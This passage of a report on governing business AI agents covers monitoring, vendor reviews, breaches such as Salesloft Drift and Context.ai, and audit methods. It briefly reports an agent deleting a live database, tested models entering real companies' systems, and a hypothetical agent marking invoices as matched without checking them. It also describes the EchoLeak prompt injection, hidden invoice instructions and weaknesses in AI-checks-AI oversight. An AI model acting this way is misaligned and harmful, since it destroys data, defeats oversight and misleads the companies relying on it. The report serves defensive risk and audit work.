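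Neither method is much use against a rare destructive act. Suppose the agent merges two suppliers' records while handling an invoice and wipes one payment history. That one extra error among 4,500 invoices raises the week's true error rate from 0.50 to 0.52 per cent, well within normal variation. The sample has only a one in nine chance of including the invoice, and even if the reviewer finds the error, the history has already gone. A daily sample would not have helped PocketOS either, because its agent deleted the live database in nine seconds.

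The agent may not have drifted. It may always have had a one in 100,000 chance of making such a merger, and the company may not have run it for long enough to see one before. Drift monitoring would not catch this, because it looks for changes in the agent and there would be none.

Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests that monitoring cover "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. For the manufacturer, this would mean watching particular actions as well as the error rate. The system could alert someone to every merger of supplier records, every deletion and every change of bank details. There might be only a few dozen of these a week, so a person could review each one. The alert would be most useful if the system held the action until that review.

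The manufacturer can also count near misses. Suppose its agent tries to pay an unconfirmed account once in every 2,000 invoices and the payment system blocks each attempt. The manufacturer loses nothing, but its log records about ten attempts a month. If that number rises to 40, managers can investigate before the agent finds a route that the payment system does not block. Hsu and colleagues similarly count prohibited attempts during testing, including those that a control blocks. However, the log records near misses only for actions that someone has already thought to prohibit, and the manufacturer might have no rule against merging suppliers until a merger causes harm.

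## Vendor risk reviews

A company that buys an agent also depends on how the supplier runs its business. Suppose a manufacturer rents an invoice agent from a small software company, which rents the underlying model from a large AI developer. The manufacturer can test how the agent handles an invoice, but it cannot see where the software company keeps the manufacturer's credentials or how it decides to change the model. A vendor risk review is meant to find this out. It rests on the assumptions that the company knows who its suppliers are, that they can describe their products accurately, and that the products will change little before the next review.

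### Ranking and questioning the supplier

No company can examine every supplier closely, so a review begins by ranking them. If the manufacturer ranked suppliers by spending, a $30,000 subscription for the invoice agent would rank alongside the office cleaning contract, although the agent can pay out up to $4.5 million a day. Ranking by what the product can read, change and pay would put it near the top. But the ranking depends on how the buyer describes the product, which may get a light review if a manager calls it "invoice-reading software".

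The supplier then fills in a security questionnaire about matters such as encryption, staff access and past breaches. For an agent product, the manufacturer would need to add some questions:

- Whose model does the agent use, and who decides when to change it?
- Which actions can the agent take, and which can the customer switch off?
- Where does the supplier store customers' credentials, and would a stolen one work from another computer?
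- Does the log record each action under the agent's own name?

The supplier's answers can expose a poor design before the manufacturer buys it, but they leave out any weakness the supplier doesn't know about. A supplier that wants the sale also has a reason to be optimistic.

### What a SOC 2 report proves

Reviewers usually also ask for independent evidence, most often a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes this as an examination by certified public accountants of a service company's controls over customers' data. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The manufacturer would also want the related SOC 1 report because it covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting.

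A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, if the supplier says it closes former employees' accounts within a day, the accountant might pick 25 people who left during the period, check when their accounts were closed and report any late closures. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but it concerns how the supplier runs its business and doesn't show whether its agent makes mistakes such as paying the wrong company.

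Processing integrity comes closest to the agent's own work, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. However, only security is compulsory in a SOC 2 report, and the supplier chooses whether to add the other categories. The report may also leave out the supplier's own suppliers, under what accountants call the carve-out method. The manufacturer could therefore receive a clean report on its invoice agent that excludes the developer of the model that selects payments. The report also lists controls that the supplier assumed customers would run themselves, such as limiting what the agent's account can do. If the manufacturer never reads that list, it may think the supplier is running those controls.

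Some SOC 2 reports may be worth very little. Dozens of software vendors sell tools for preparing them, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't sign the reports, so they refer clients to accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the journal that you can compare five such reports and "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman competes with these cheaper firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing them.

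In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

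In a May 2026 alert, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, told the accountants who inspect other firms' work that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If they see warning signs such as unrealistic deadlines, they may compare about five files and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A customer sees only its own supplier's report, but it can check whether the system description mentions the agent and the credentials it holds. If it doesn't, the accountant may have examined a different product from the one the customer is buying.

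### Contract, reassessment and exit

A contract can give the manufacturer rights it would not otherwise have, such as notice before the supplier changes the model, prompt warning of a breach, access to the agent's logs, and the names of subcontractors. If the supplier refuses to promise notice of model changes, the manufacturer at least learns that they may come without warning. But a customer that spends $30,000 a year may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

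Yearly reassessment repeats the questionnaire and replaces the old assurance report with a new one. This can reveal a change of owner, a new subcontractor or a lapsed report. It is too slow to catch what happens between reviews, and a Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended.

The exit plan describes how the customer would recover its data and move to another supplier. For an agent, the plan also needs to list every credential the supplier holds, who will cancel it, and when. Software that only stores records poses little risk once the customer has removed its data, but a former agent supplier may still have working credentials for the customer's other systems.

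### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use on their websites, mostly for sales. It connects to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. To connect, it holds OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act in another without the user's password.

The attacker started with Salesloft, which, The Record notes, had acquired Drift the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from it and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August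 to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

More than 700 Drift customers were targets. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), found that the attacker first logged in on 12 August, spent several days exploring, and on 17 August exported the text of the company's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the breach affected it. The stolen text contained 104 credentials for Cloudflare's own services, which the company replaced after finding no sign of misuse.

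The attacker needed only the tokens that Salesloft stored to let Drift's agent work in customers' systems, and the agent itself made no error.

The usual review documents would have been little help. Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, said in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and "probably hundreds, if not thousands of others". A yearly reassessment on a random date would have had about a 3 per cent chance of falling within those 11 days in August. As of 2026, Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page for customers' reviewers, lists annual audits, annual penetration tests, subcontractors and an AI policy. A reviewer could check every item and still not know whether a stolen token would work from an attacker's computer.

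Cutting off Drift's access sooner would have protected Zscaler. It had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but planned to keep the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attacker used the token before then. The caution is understandable, since cancelling a token too early can break something, but Zscaler could have blocked the connection first and deleted the token later.

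Okta, which sells identity and login software, was also a Drift customer, and it lost nothing. It accepted Drift's tokens only from a set range of network addresses, so the attacker's attempts from elsewhere failed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) explains that since late 2023 the company has required its critical software suppliers to support certain features:

- login through the customer's central sign-on system
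- automatic creation and removal of accounts
- limits on the network addresses from which people can log in
- limits on the addresses and programs that can use a token
- detailed logs and alerts

The same requirements protected Okta when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, in October 2025. This evidence is limited because Okta sells products that provide some of these features, and the comparison covers only two companies. But Okta and Zscaler faced the same attacker in the same month, and their outcomes clearly differed because Okta's review had led to a technical limit that worked even after the supplier failed.

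Other customers could have set the same limit, because Drift had declared its address range in advance and Salesforce supported the restriction. According to Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, many companies don't use such limits because the work is manual and can take days or weeks per supplier.

Customers could also have given Drift less access. Cloudflare used it to let website visitors get in touch, but the stolen credential gave access to the text of support cases. A reviewer who had asked why a chat tool needed those cases might have limited the loss, even without knowing anything about Salesloft's security.

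### Changes after the review

Salesloft's customers at least knew they had a supplier. A review can also miss a risk because the product changes after approval, or because an important part of it belongs to a company nobody reviewed.

Suppose the manufacturer approves its invoice agent in January, and in March the software company switches to a cheaper model. Every answer in the questionnaire may still be true. A SOC 2 auditor could later confirm that the software company followed its own change procedure, but the company's tests would not include the manufacturer's invoices. A contract that gives the manufacturer 30 days' notice and early access to the new version would help more, because the manufacturer could test that version on its 1,000 old invoices before the switch. The software company can only promise this if the model's developer gives it enough notice.

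Suppliers also add agents to software that a company has already approved. The original review of the manufacturer's accounting package would have covered how the supplier stores records, because storing records was all the package did. If an update lets the package send payment reminders or correct entries, the manufacturer needs to review it again as software that takes actions. The contract could require the supplier to leave such features off until the manufacturer turns them on. An administrator can easily check this by looking at the settings after each update.

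The review may never cover the company that develops the model. The manufacturer has its contract with the software company, so it has no right to question the developer or inspect the developer's controls. A list of subcontractors may name the developer, but probably not which model the agent uses or what the developer does with the invoices. If the manufacturer reviews each supplier separately, it can also miss that several suppliers' agents use the same model.

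An approved product from a supplier the company knows well can still have an undiscovered flaw. One example is EchoLeak, the June 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve an attacker's email along with the company's own data and follow instructions hidden in the email, even if the employee had not clicked anything in it. Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as a demonstration, with no documented harm to a customer.

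A vendor review would almost certainly not have found this particular flaw, but it could have identified the dangerous design by asking whether the product reads outsiders' messages and confidential files together, and whether it can send anything out. That design would be a reason to keep the most sensitive files out of the product's reach, but rarely a reason to reject the product, because most useful email assistants share it.

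Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Remote changes undermine a customer's earlier approval of a product, but they also let the supplier fix a flaw for everyone at once. A contract that required 30 days' notice of every change would have left customers exposed for another month, so the notice period should exclude urgent security fixes.

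### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

An employee can give an agent access to company systems without anyone buying anything. This happened at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. The access path had five steps, according to Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026):

1. Context.ai released an office product in June 2025 whose AI agents could take actions in a user's other applications.
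2. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
3. In March 2026 an attacker got into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably took some users' OAuth tokens.
4. The attacker used a token to take over the employee's Google account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account.
5. Inside Vercel's systems, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys.

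The attack may have begun a month earlier. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Hudson Rock found that malware had stolen a Context.ai employee's work credentials in February. The employee had apparently been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock presents the theft as a possible origin of the breach, while Trend Micro treats it as the start.

Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October. It has said only that the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a small number of accounts it found later.

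A vendor review could not have worked, because Vercel was not a Context.ai customer and had no reason to start one. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that companies should define third parties by their access, whether or not anyone pays them. That is a better definition, but with it alone, Vercel's risk department still would not have known that an employee had clicked "Allow All". Google's business accounts let administrators block outside applications until someone approves them. With that setting on, the employee's request would have gone to an administrator, who could have started a review or refused.

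Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, and Vercel's account attributes the breach to the compromise at Context.ai without discussing those settings. If Context.ai is right, Vercel did not apply a technical limit it already had available, much as many Drift customers did not apply address limits.

A formal contract requiring prompt notice of a breach would not have produced a warning about stolen tokens in March, because Context.ai did not yet know about them. The company noticed the intrusion that month, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer that it believed was affected. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken tokens.

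Vercel's customers had even less chance of finding the problem. They may have reviewed Vercel carefully, but they could not have known about an office tool that one of its employees had tried. They could have marked their variables as "sensitive", which would have stopped anyone from reading them back. As with Railway's tokens in the PocketOS deletion, customers had to choose the safer option themselves. Vercel has since made it the default for new variables.

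Neither breach required an attack on an AI model. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that agents make an old problem worse, because their vendors hold many tokens with broad permissions and are often young companies without mature security. The comparison below uses both breaches to assess the steps of a review.

| Step | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Could have shown that a chat tool had access to customer records | Nobody had listed Context.ai |
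| Questionnaire | Salesloft passed Zscaler's | Might have exposed the need for "Allow All" access |
| SOC 2 report | Unlikely to reveal that stolen tokens would work elsewhere | Unlikely to have revealed this either |
| Contract | Cloudflare heard six days after the main theft | Context.ai did not know in March that tokens were missing |
| Yearly reassessment | About a 3 per cent chance of falling during the theft | No first review to repeat |
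| Exit plan | Would have protected Zscaler | Cancelling the token when Context.ai closed the product in March might have helped |
| Technical limit on the connection | Protected Okta | Blocking unapproved applications would have stopped the employee's grant |

### Harm from another organisation's agent

An agent can also harm a company that has bought nothing from an AI developer and whose employees haven't connected any AI tools. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered real companies' systems. A company with no connection to the agent has no supplier to rank or contract to negotiate, so it has to rely on ordinary security to keep the agent out, as it would with a human intruder.

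A less dramatic version could arise in normal trade if a customer's purchasing agent orders 1,000 parts from the manufacturer instead of 100. The manufacturer may make them before anybody notices. It could agree with regular customers that a person must confirm unusually large orders. It can't make that agreement with a stranger's agent, but its own order system can still hold any order ten times larger than usual.

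### What the US guidance and EU rules require

The 2023 US interagency guidance covers more relationships than many companies' supplier lists. It defines a third-party relationship as any business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", so a bank should not exclude a tool merely because it is free. Banks should keep an inventory of these relationships and, when negotiating contracts, consider terms on performance, audit rights, subcontractors, notice of significant changes, and termination. A bank that hands work to a supplier is still responsible for making sure it is done safely and legally.

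The guidance addresses most of the gaps in principle, but it lacks the force of law and leaves each bank to decide how much review a relationship needs. An examiner could criticise a bank that never asked which model its payment agent uses, but the guidance doesn't explicitly require the bank to ask. Its broad definition of a relationship also helps little when an employee clicks "Allow All", because the bank can't add a relationship to its inventory until it knows about it.

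The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and more specific. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of all their contracts for information and communications technology services. Before signing one, they must assess the supplier and the risk of relying on it too heavily. The contract must state, among other things, where the supplier processes data and when the customer can end the contract.

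DORA requires more where a service supports a "critical or important" function. The contract must then set precise performance targets, require the supplier to give notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. It must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the service and on what conditions. The firm needs an exit strategy, and the supplier must keep the service running for an adequate transition period. An auditor can check the contract for these clauses, so a firm that omits one is clearly in breach.

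These clauses would make it easier for a European bank to learn who supplies its agent's model, but they might not ensure that the bank is warned before every model update. If a new version reads dates differently, the supplier could argue that it had nothing to report because the service still meets its targets. To require a report, the bank would need a target that the change would breach, such as a minimum share of invoices that the agent pays on the right date.

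Like the US inventory, DORA's register can miss a free tool that an employee connects. The tool's online terms may count as a contract, but nobody will enter them in the register if nobody knows about them. A separate part of DORA is more useful here because it requires firms to limit access to their systems to legitimate and approved uses. A bank that let any employee grant "Allow All" would have trouble meeting that requirement, regardless of its vendor reviews. The manufacturer is subject to neither set of rules, though it could copy DORA's contract clauses.

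### Whether audits of AI developers would help customers

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

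The audits could address the part of a vendor review that customers find hardest. The manufacturer has no practical way to inspect the developer of its agent's model, but an auditor inside the company could. To be useful to a customer, the auditor's report would have to answer questions such as these:

- Which models and services did the auditor examine, and over what period?
- How does the developer test a new version, and how much notice do customers get?
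- Who at the developer can read customers' data?
- Which controls failed, and has the developer fixed them?

A SOC 2 Type 2 report already covers some of these questions for conventional services, and suppliers can share it with customers in confidence. The new audits could work the same way, but they may focus on dangers to the public, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. An auditor could assess those dangers well without examining anything that affects invoice payments. A summary would be of almost no use to the manufacturer if it showed only that the developer has a safety team and an outside auditor.

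Even a detailed report would cover only the model developer. Neither Salesloft nor Context.ai is among the six companies, and better controls at a model developer would not have protected the tokens they stored. The auditor also would not know that the manufacturer had connected its agent to an account that can release $50,000. The manufacturer could still require its software supplier to obtain the developer's report and disclose any failed control that affects the agent. The supplier is the developer's customer, so it has a better chance of getting the report.

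## The three lines and internal audit

Even a good audit of the model developer would not cover how the manufacturer set up its own agent, so the manufacturer has to check that itself. The three lines model divides this work among the department that runs the agent, the specialists who challenge that department, and internal audit.

### Who does what when a department deploys an agent

Before the manufacturer's head of accounts payable could put the invoice agent into service, Serine would have the first line answer several questions. Does the agent draft, recommend or act? Which inputs may it not use? How much uncertainty, or how many exceptions, should pause its work? Who decides whether the agent still fits the company's risk appetite if the supplier updates the model? COSO adds that each AI tool needs a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results.

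The second line then turns general principles into thresholds by deciding how far the error rate may move before somebody reviews the agent, what evidence staff must keep, and which model changes count as material. IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a consultancy's white paper for banks and insurers, divides monitoring similarly. The first line runs the monitoring tools and contains failures, the second looks for patterns across incidents, and the third assesses whether the other two responded effectively and in time.

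| Line at the manufacturer | Before the agent starts | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable (first) | Decides which payments need a person | Runs the daily checks, holds doubtful payments and answers for losses |
| Risk and security staff (second) | Challenge the access rights and test results | Review error trends and can demand changes |
| Internal audit (third) | May advise, but does not design or approve the controls | Selects past payments and tests whether the controls worked |

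### Where the division weakens

Several people can each own part of an agent without anyone owning all of it. At the manufacturer, finance owns the invoice process, IT created the agent's account, and the purchasing manager asked for the right to edit supplier records. If the agent merges two suppliers and wipes a payment history, each of them can truthfully point to a decision someone else made. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and reported uncertainty about who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Naming an owner in the inventory will not help if that person can't change the agent's access or pause it.

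The second line may also lack the skill to challenge a technical team. A risk officer can confirm that a test report exists without noticing that all 1,000 test invoices came from three suppliers. COSO says companies may need to recruit people who understand AI into their risk, compliance and audit departments. IBM Promontory says risk departments are starting to use agents themselves, for example to interpret regulations, and so depend on the kind of system they have to challenge. If the risk officer asks an AI tool to summarise the test report, the summary may not mention that the invoices came from only three suppliers.

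In some companies one technical team builds the agent, tests it and monitors it. Suppose this team counts an invoice as correct whenever the agent marks it as matched. The test before release and the dashboard afterwards would both show nearly perfect accuracy, even if the agent marked invoices as matched without checking them. COSO wants companies to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. A small company may have only two people who understand the agent, but it could still have a clerk outside the team choose the test invoices and write down the correct payments, because this task requires knowledge of invoices, not AI.

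### Whether the three lines model still holds

Serine and IBM Promontory both think companies can keep the three lines model. IBM Promontory argues that agents require no new governance system, only more explicit and continuous use of the existing one. Both have a commercial interest, since Serine co-founded a software vendor and IBM Promontory sells advice to banks. But any replacement would still need somebody to run the agent's controls, somebody to challenge them and somebody independent to check.

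The case against the model comes partly from banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the Libor interest-rate scandal, wrote in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. In *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) wrote that front-line staff had incentives to take risks, second-line staff often lacked independence or expertise, and internal auditors' risk assessments could be subjective. They proposed adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line, so they evidently thought the first three were worth keeping.

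Agents make some of these weaknesses worse. A department that bought an agent to save labour has a reason to resist anyone who wants to pause it. Speed is also a problem, because the manufacturer's agent handles 20,000 invoices between monthly risk meetings and 240,000 between annual audits.

The three lines model assigns responsibility but doesn't itself stop a payment, so whether it works for agents depends on what each line can do. At the manufacturer, accounts payable should be able to hold a supplier's payments without asking IT. The risk department should be able to refuse a launch, with any dispute going to the board instead of the head of finance. Internal audit should be able to read the agent's logs without going through the team that built it.

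The second line's power should be limited. If risk staff approved every large payment, they would be running part of the process, and only internal audit could challenge it. The commission criticised this kind of blurred responsibility.

### How an audit tests a control

An auditor first asks whether a control is well designed, meaning it would prevent or detect the failure if everybody followed it. The auditor then tests whether it worked over a period, often a year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, requires both steps in audits of controls over financial reporting. Internal auditors work in much the same way.

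For example, the manufacturer requires a clerk to phone a supplier before new bank details take effect. The auditor follows one change from start to finish and finds that the clerk takes the phone number from a record the agent can edit. The rule's design is weak, so there is little point in testing whether clerks made the calls.

Once the manufacturer requires clerks to take the phone number from the signed contract, the auditor can test how the control operates. The auditor picks 60 of the year's 720 changes of bank details at random and looks for a record of each call, including who made it, which number they rang and whether the payment was held. If all 60 are in order, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that clerks skipped the call in no more than about 5 per cent of cases, or roughly 35 changes. That may be good enough if other controls back this one up.

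Auditors usually test an automated control less than a manual one. If a conventional payment system blocks one payment over $5,000, it will block the next one too, so an auditor may test the rule once and then check that nobody could have changed the program without approval. An agent looks like an automated control, but it may treat the same invoice differently tomorrow, so the auditor has to sample its work as if a person had done it.

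### What a sample can miss

Suppose the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a sample of 60, this is about 6 per cent. The agent would make about 240 wrong payments a year, and the auditor would usually find none of them.

| Payments in the sample | Chance of containing an error | Hours at three minutes each |
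|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 3 |
| 300 | 26% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 150 |

Model updates weaken the sample further. If the supplier changed the model at the end of September, a sample of 60 spread evenly over the year would contain only 15 payments by the new version. Fifteen clean results are consistent with an error rate as high as 18 per cent. An auditor who wants the usual level of assurance about each version needs a full sample from each. In a year with three updates, that could mean four samples of 60, or 240 payments.

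ERMProtect, a consultancy, is only partly right to argue that audits based on sampling work for static systems because these always behave the same way, which agents often don't. Random selection does not depend on consistent behaviour, and auditors sampled the work of inconsistent people long before companies had computers. But agents do undermine the practice of testing an automated control only once, and they make it riskier to assume that last quarter's results still apply. Finding rare errors also takes a sample much larger than 60, whether agents or clerks make them.

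### Testing every payment by computer

The manufacturer has a record of all 240,000 payments, so an auditor can write a conventional program to check each of them against fixed rules:

- Do two payments have the same supplier, amount and invoice number?
- Had a person confirmed the bank account?
- Does the purchase order exist, and did anyone change it after the invoice arrived?
- Did one account both edit the supplier's record and release the payment?

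Testing every transaction by computer would find every exact duplicate and every payment to an unconfirmed account, however rare. ISACA's 2026 update to its IT audit framework moves in this direction by adding data analytics, continuous assurance and AI governance. The update also revises the guidance on choosing and evaluating samples, so ISACA evidently doesn't expect computer testing to replace sampling.

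A program finds only the errors that somebody has written a rule for. A forged invoice will pass if it agrees with a purchase order that the fraudster also forged. The test is also worthless where the agent wrote both records that the program compares. A rule that flags 1 per cent of good payments would produce about 2,400 false alarms a year, which would take 120 hours to check at three minutes each.

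An auditor who tests every payment also learns little about a control that nobody has tried to get past. If clerks skipped every phone call but no fraudster sent an invoice that year, every payment would look correct, so the auditor still has to sample the call records.

Accounts payable might come to rely on the auditor's program to catch duplicates. Internal audit would then be running a first-line control and could no longer judge it independently. It would be better to hand the program to accounts payable, which could run it every day while there is still time to recover the money. Internal audit could then test whether staff follow up on the duplicates the program finds.

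### The evidence an auditor needs

To find out how the agent came to make a $4,800 payment, an auditor would need:

- the agent's instructions on that day, the model version and its settings
- the documents it read, including any hidden text
- each tool call, meaning each request the agent sent to another system, and the reply
- the credential it used
- any approval, with what the approver saw

COSO wants companies to keep similar records, along with source references and any confidence scores. It describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork" and accepts less documentation for less significant uses. Serine adds that people outside the engineering team must be able to understand the logs, and that a company should be able to show what happened when a reviewer disagreed with the system. Records of these disagreements are valuable because they can reveal that an approver's objections never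 change anything, in which case the approver has no real authority.

The company must also keep the logs long enough for an auditor to review them. Serine notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. The manufacturer's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but if the company kept its logs for only that minimum, an auditor who arrived at the end of the year would find no logs from the first half.

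*Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports a European ISACA poll of 681 professionals. Only 42 per cent were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to its leaders or regulators, and 11 per cent were completely confident.

Running the agent again is a poor substitute for logs. The supplier may have replaced the model, and the records the agent read may have changed, sometimes because the agent changed them. A rerun in the live system might also pay an invoice twice, so the auditor would need a separate copy of the system as it was when the agent first ran.

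Even the same model can give different answers to the same input. Engineers can turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, but small differences in arithmetic remain because a server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off. The paper also shows how to remove the variation by changing the software that runs the model, but a company that rents its model can't make that change itself.

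The auditor can still check whether the payment was right by comparing the original invoice, order and delivery record by hand. But the auditor needs the logs to tell whether the agent followed the procedure or paid correctly by luck.

### When management relies on AI in financial reporting

COSO's reliance test determines how much of this evidence a company needs for its accounts. Management relies on AI when it uses the output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. If the manufacturer's controller signs off the month's unpaid bills because the agent reports matching every invoice, the company has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support its conclusion.

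Under COSO's guidance, a company whose staff repeat the agent's invoice matching does not count as relying on the agent and may keep less evidence, but COSO sets no minimum for how many invoices staff must recheck. A controller whose staff rechecked ten of 20,000 invoices could claim not to rely on the agent, even though the other 19,990 entries would depend on it. An auditor should ask whether the rechecked sample is large enough to support the accounts without the agent's report.

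The test also covers only financial reporting. An agent could delete a customer database without affecting any control over the accounts, so a company that kept good records only where COSO's test required them might have none for that incident.

### Using AI to check AI

COSO recommends that companies consider comparing the outputs of independent AI models, which it calls multi-model validation. At the manufacturer, a second model could read each invoice and work out the payment, and a person would review any invoice on which the two models disagreed. This is much cheaper than having people check all 20,000 invoices, but it misses the errors when both models make the same mistake.

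Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions mostly had a fixed set of answers, where two models can coincide by chance, so the figure for invoices could be quite different.

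These invented figures show why the overlap matters. Suppose the agent and the second model each misread 100 invoices a month. If their errors were independent, they would both misread the same invoice about once every two months. But suppose poor scans and unusual layouts confuse both, so that 40 of the 100 are the same invoices, and the models give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those.

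| Invoices in a month | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is wrong | 60 | The comparison flags them |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 16 | The comparison flags them |
| Both are wrong, with the same answer | 24 | Nobody notices |
| Only the second model is wrong | 60 | The comparison raises a false alarm |

The comparison would still catch 76 of the agent's 100 errors, and a clerk could review all 136 disagreements in about seven hours. A random sample of 200 payments would contain only about one error. But the models would agree on the other 24 errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that a payment is right.

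Attacks are harder to catch with a second model, because it reads the same invoice and a hidden instruction may redirect it too. COSO also suggests comparing AI output with a "deterministic" algorithm, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A simple program that checks the account number against a confirmed list can't read a messy scan, but instructions in the invoice can't make it approve a payment.

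The second model may also be biased when it judges the agent's work instead of doing the task itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. The manufacturer could measure this by planting known errors and counting how many the checking model catches. COSO also warns that AI monitoring systems need to be monitored.

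Internal auditors face the same issue in their own work. In a webinar poll by Gartner (2026), 93 per cent of audit leaders reported some use of AI, but 60 per cent of audit functions had no formal strategy for it. In *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI*, Shah (2026) argues that audit methods designed for manual and predictable work no longer fit, and that auditors need to redefine their standards of evidence when they use AI. If an auditor has an AI tool read 60 payment files and reports "no exceptions" without opening any, the board receives one model's unchecked assessment of another model's work.

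### Guidance for auditors and how ready they are

The Institute of Internal Auditors' AI Auditing Framework covers how an organisation governs, manages and audits AI. The institute's *AI Framework Support Tools* adds questionnaires for the audit committee, the board and risk managers. One helps the committee judge whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately, and another helps risk managers assess how well management identifies and monitors AI risks. A questionnaire could reveal that nobody is responsible for the invoice agent, but someone would still have to check the payment files to find out whether the controls worked.

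ISACA offers an AI audit toolkit, and in 2025 it announced an AI auditing certification for people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification. In *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, published in ISACA's journal, Kale (2026) writes that companies with agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval, activity logs or role-based access. Auditors have tested all of these for years, so they have experience to draw on when they audit agents.

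Surveys indicate that audit work on AI is widespread but shallow. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. However, an assessment could be anything from reading the AI policy to tracing an agent's payments.

Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027* reports how 797 senior internal auditors in the UK and the rest of Europe ranked 16 risks, including "digital disruption", which covers new technologies and AI. Digital disruption came second for both importance and severity, but last for the maturity of companies' risk management and only twelfth for the adequacy of audit coverage. Its average maturity score was still 2.87 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for the highest-scoring risk. It also came first among the risks on which auditors were increasing their coverage. The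 category is much broader than agents, so coverage of agents could be better or worse than this.

Confidence is lower still. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* reports that fewer than 30 per cent of 213 audit leaders in North America and Europe felt confident auditing AI risks. Optro sells audit software and commissioned the 2025 survey, so it benefits if auditors feel unprepared. But as recently as June 2026, an IIA webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), was partly for auditors with no work on agents in that year's plan.

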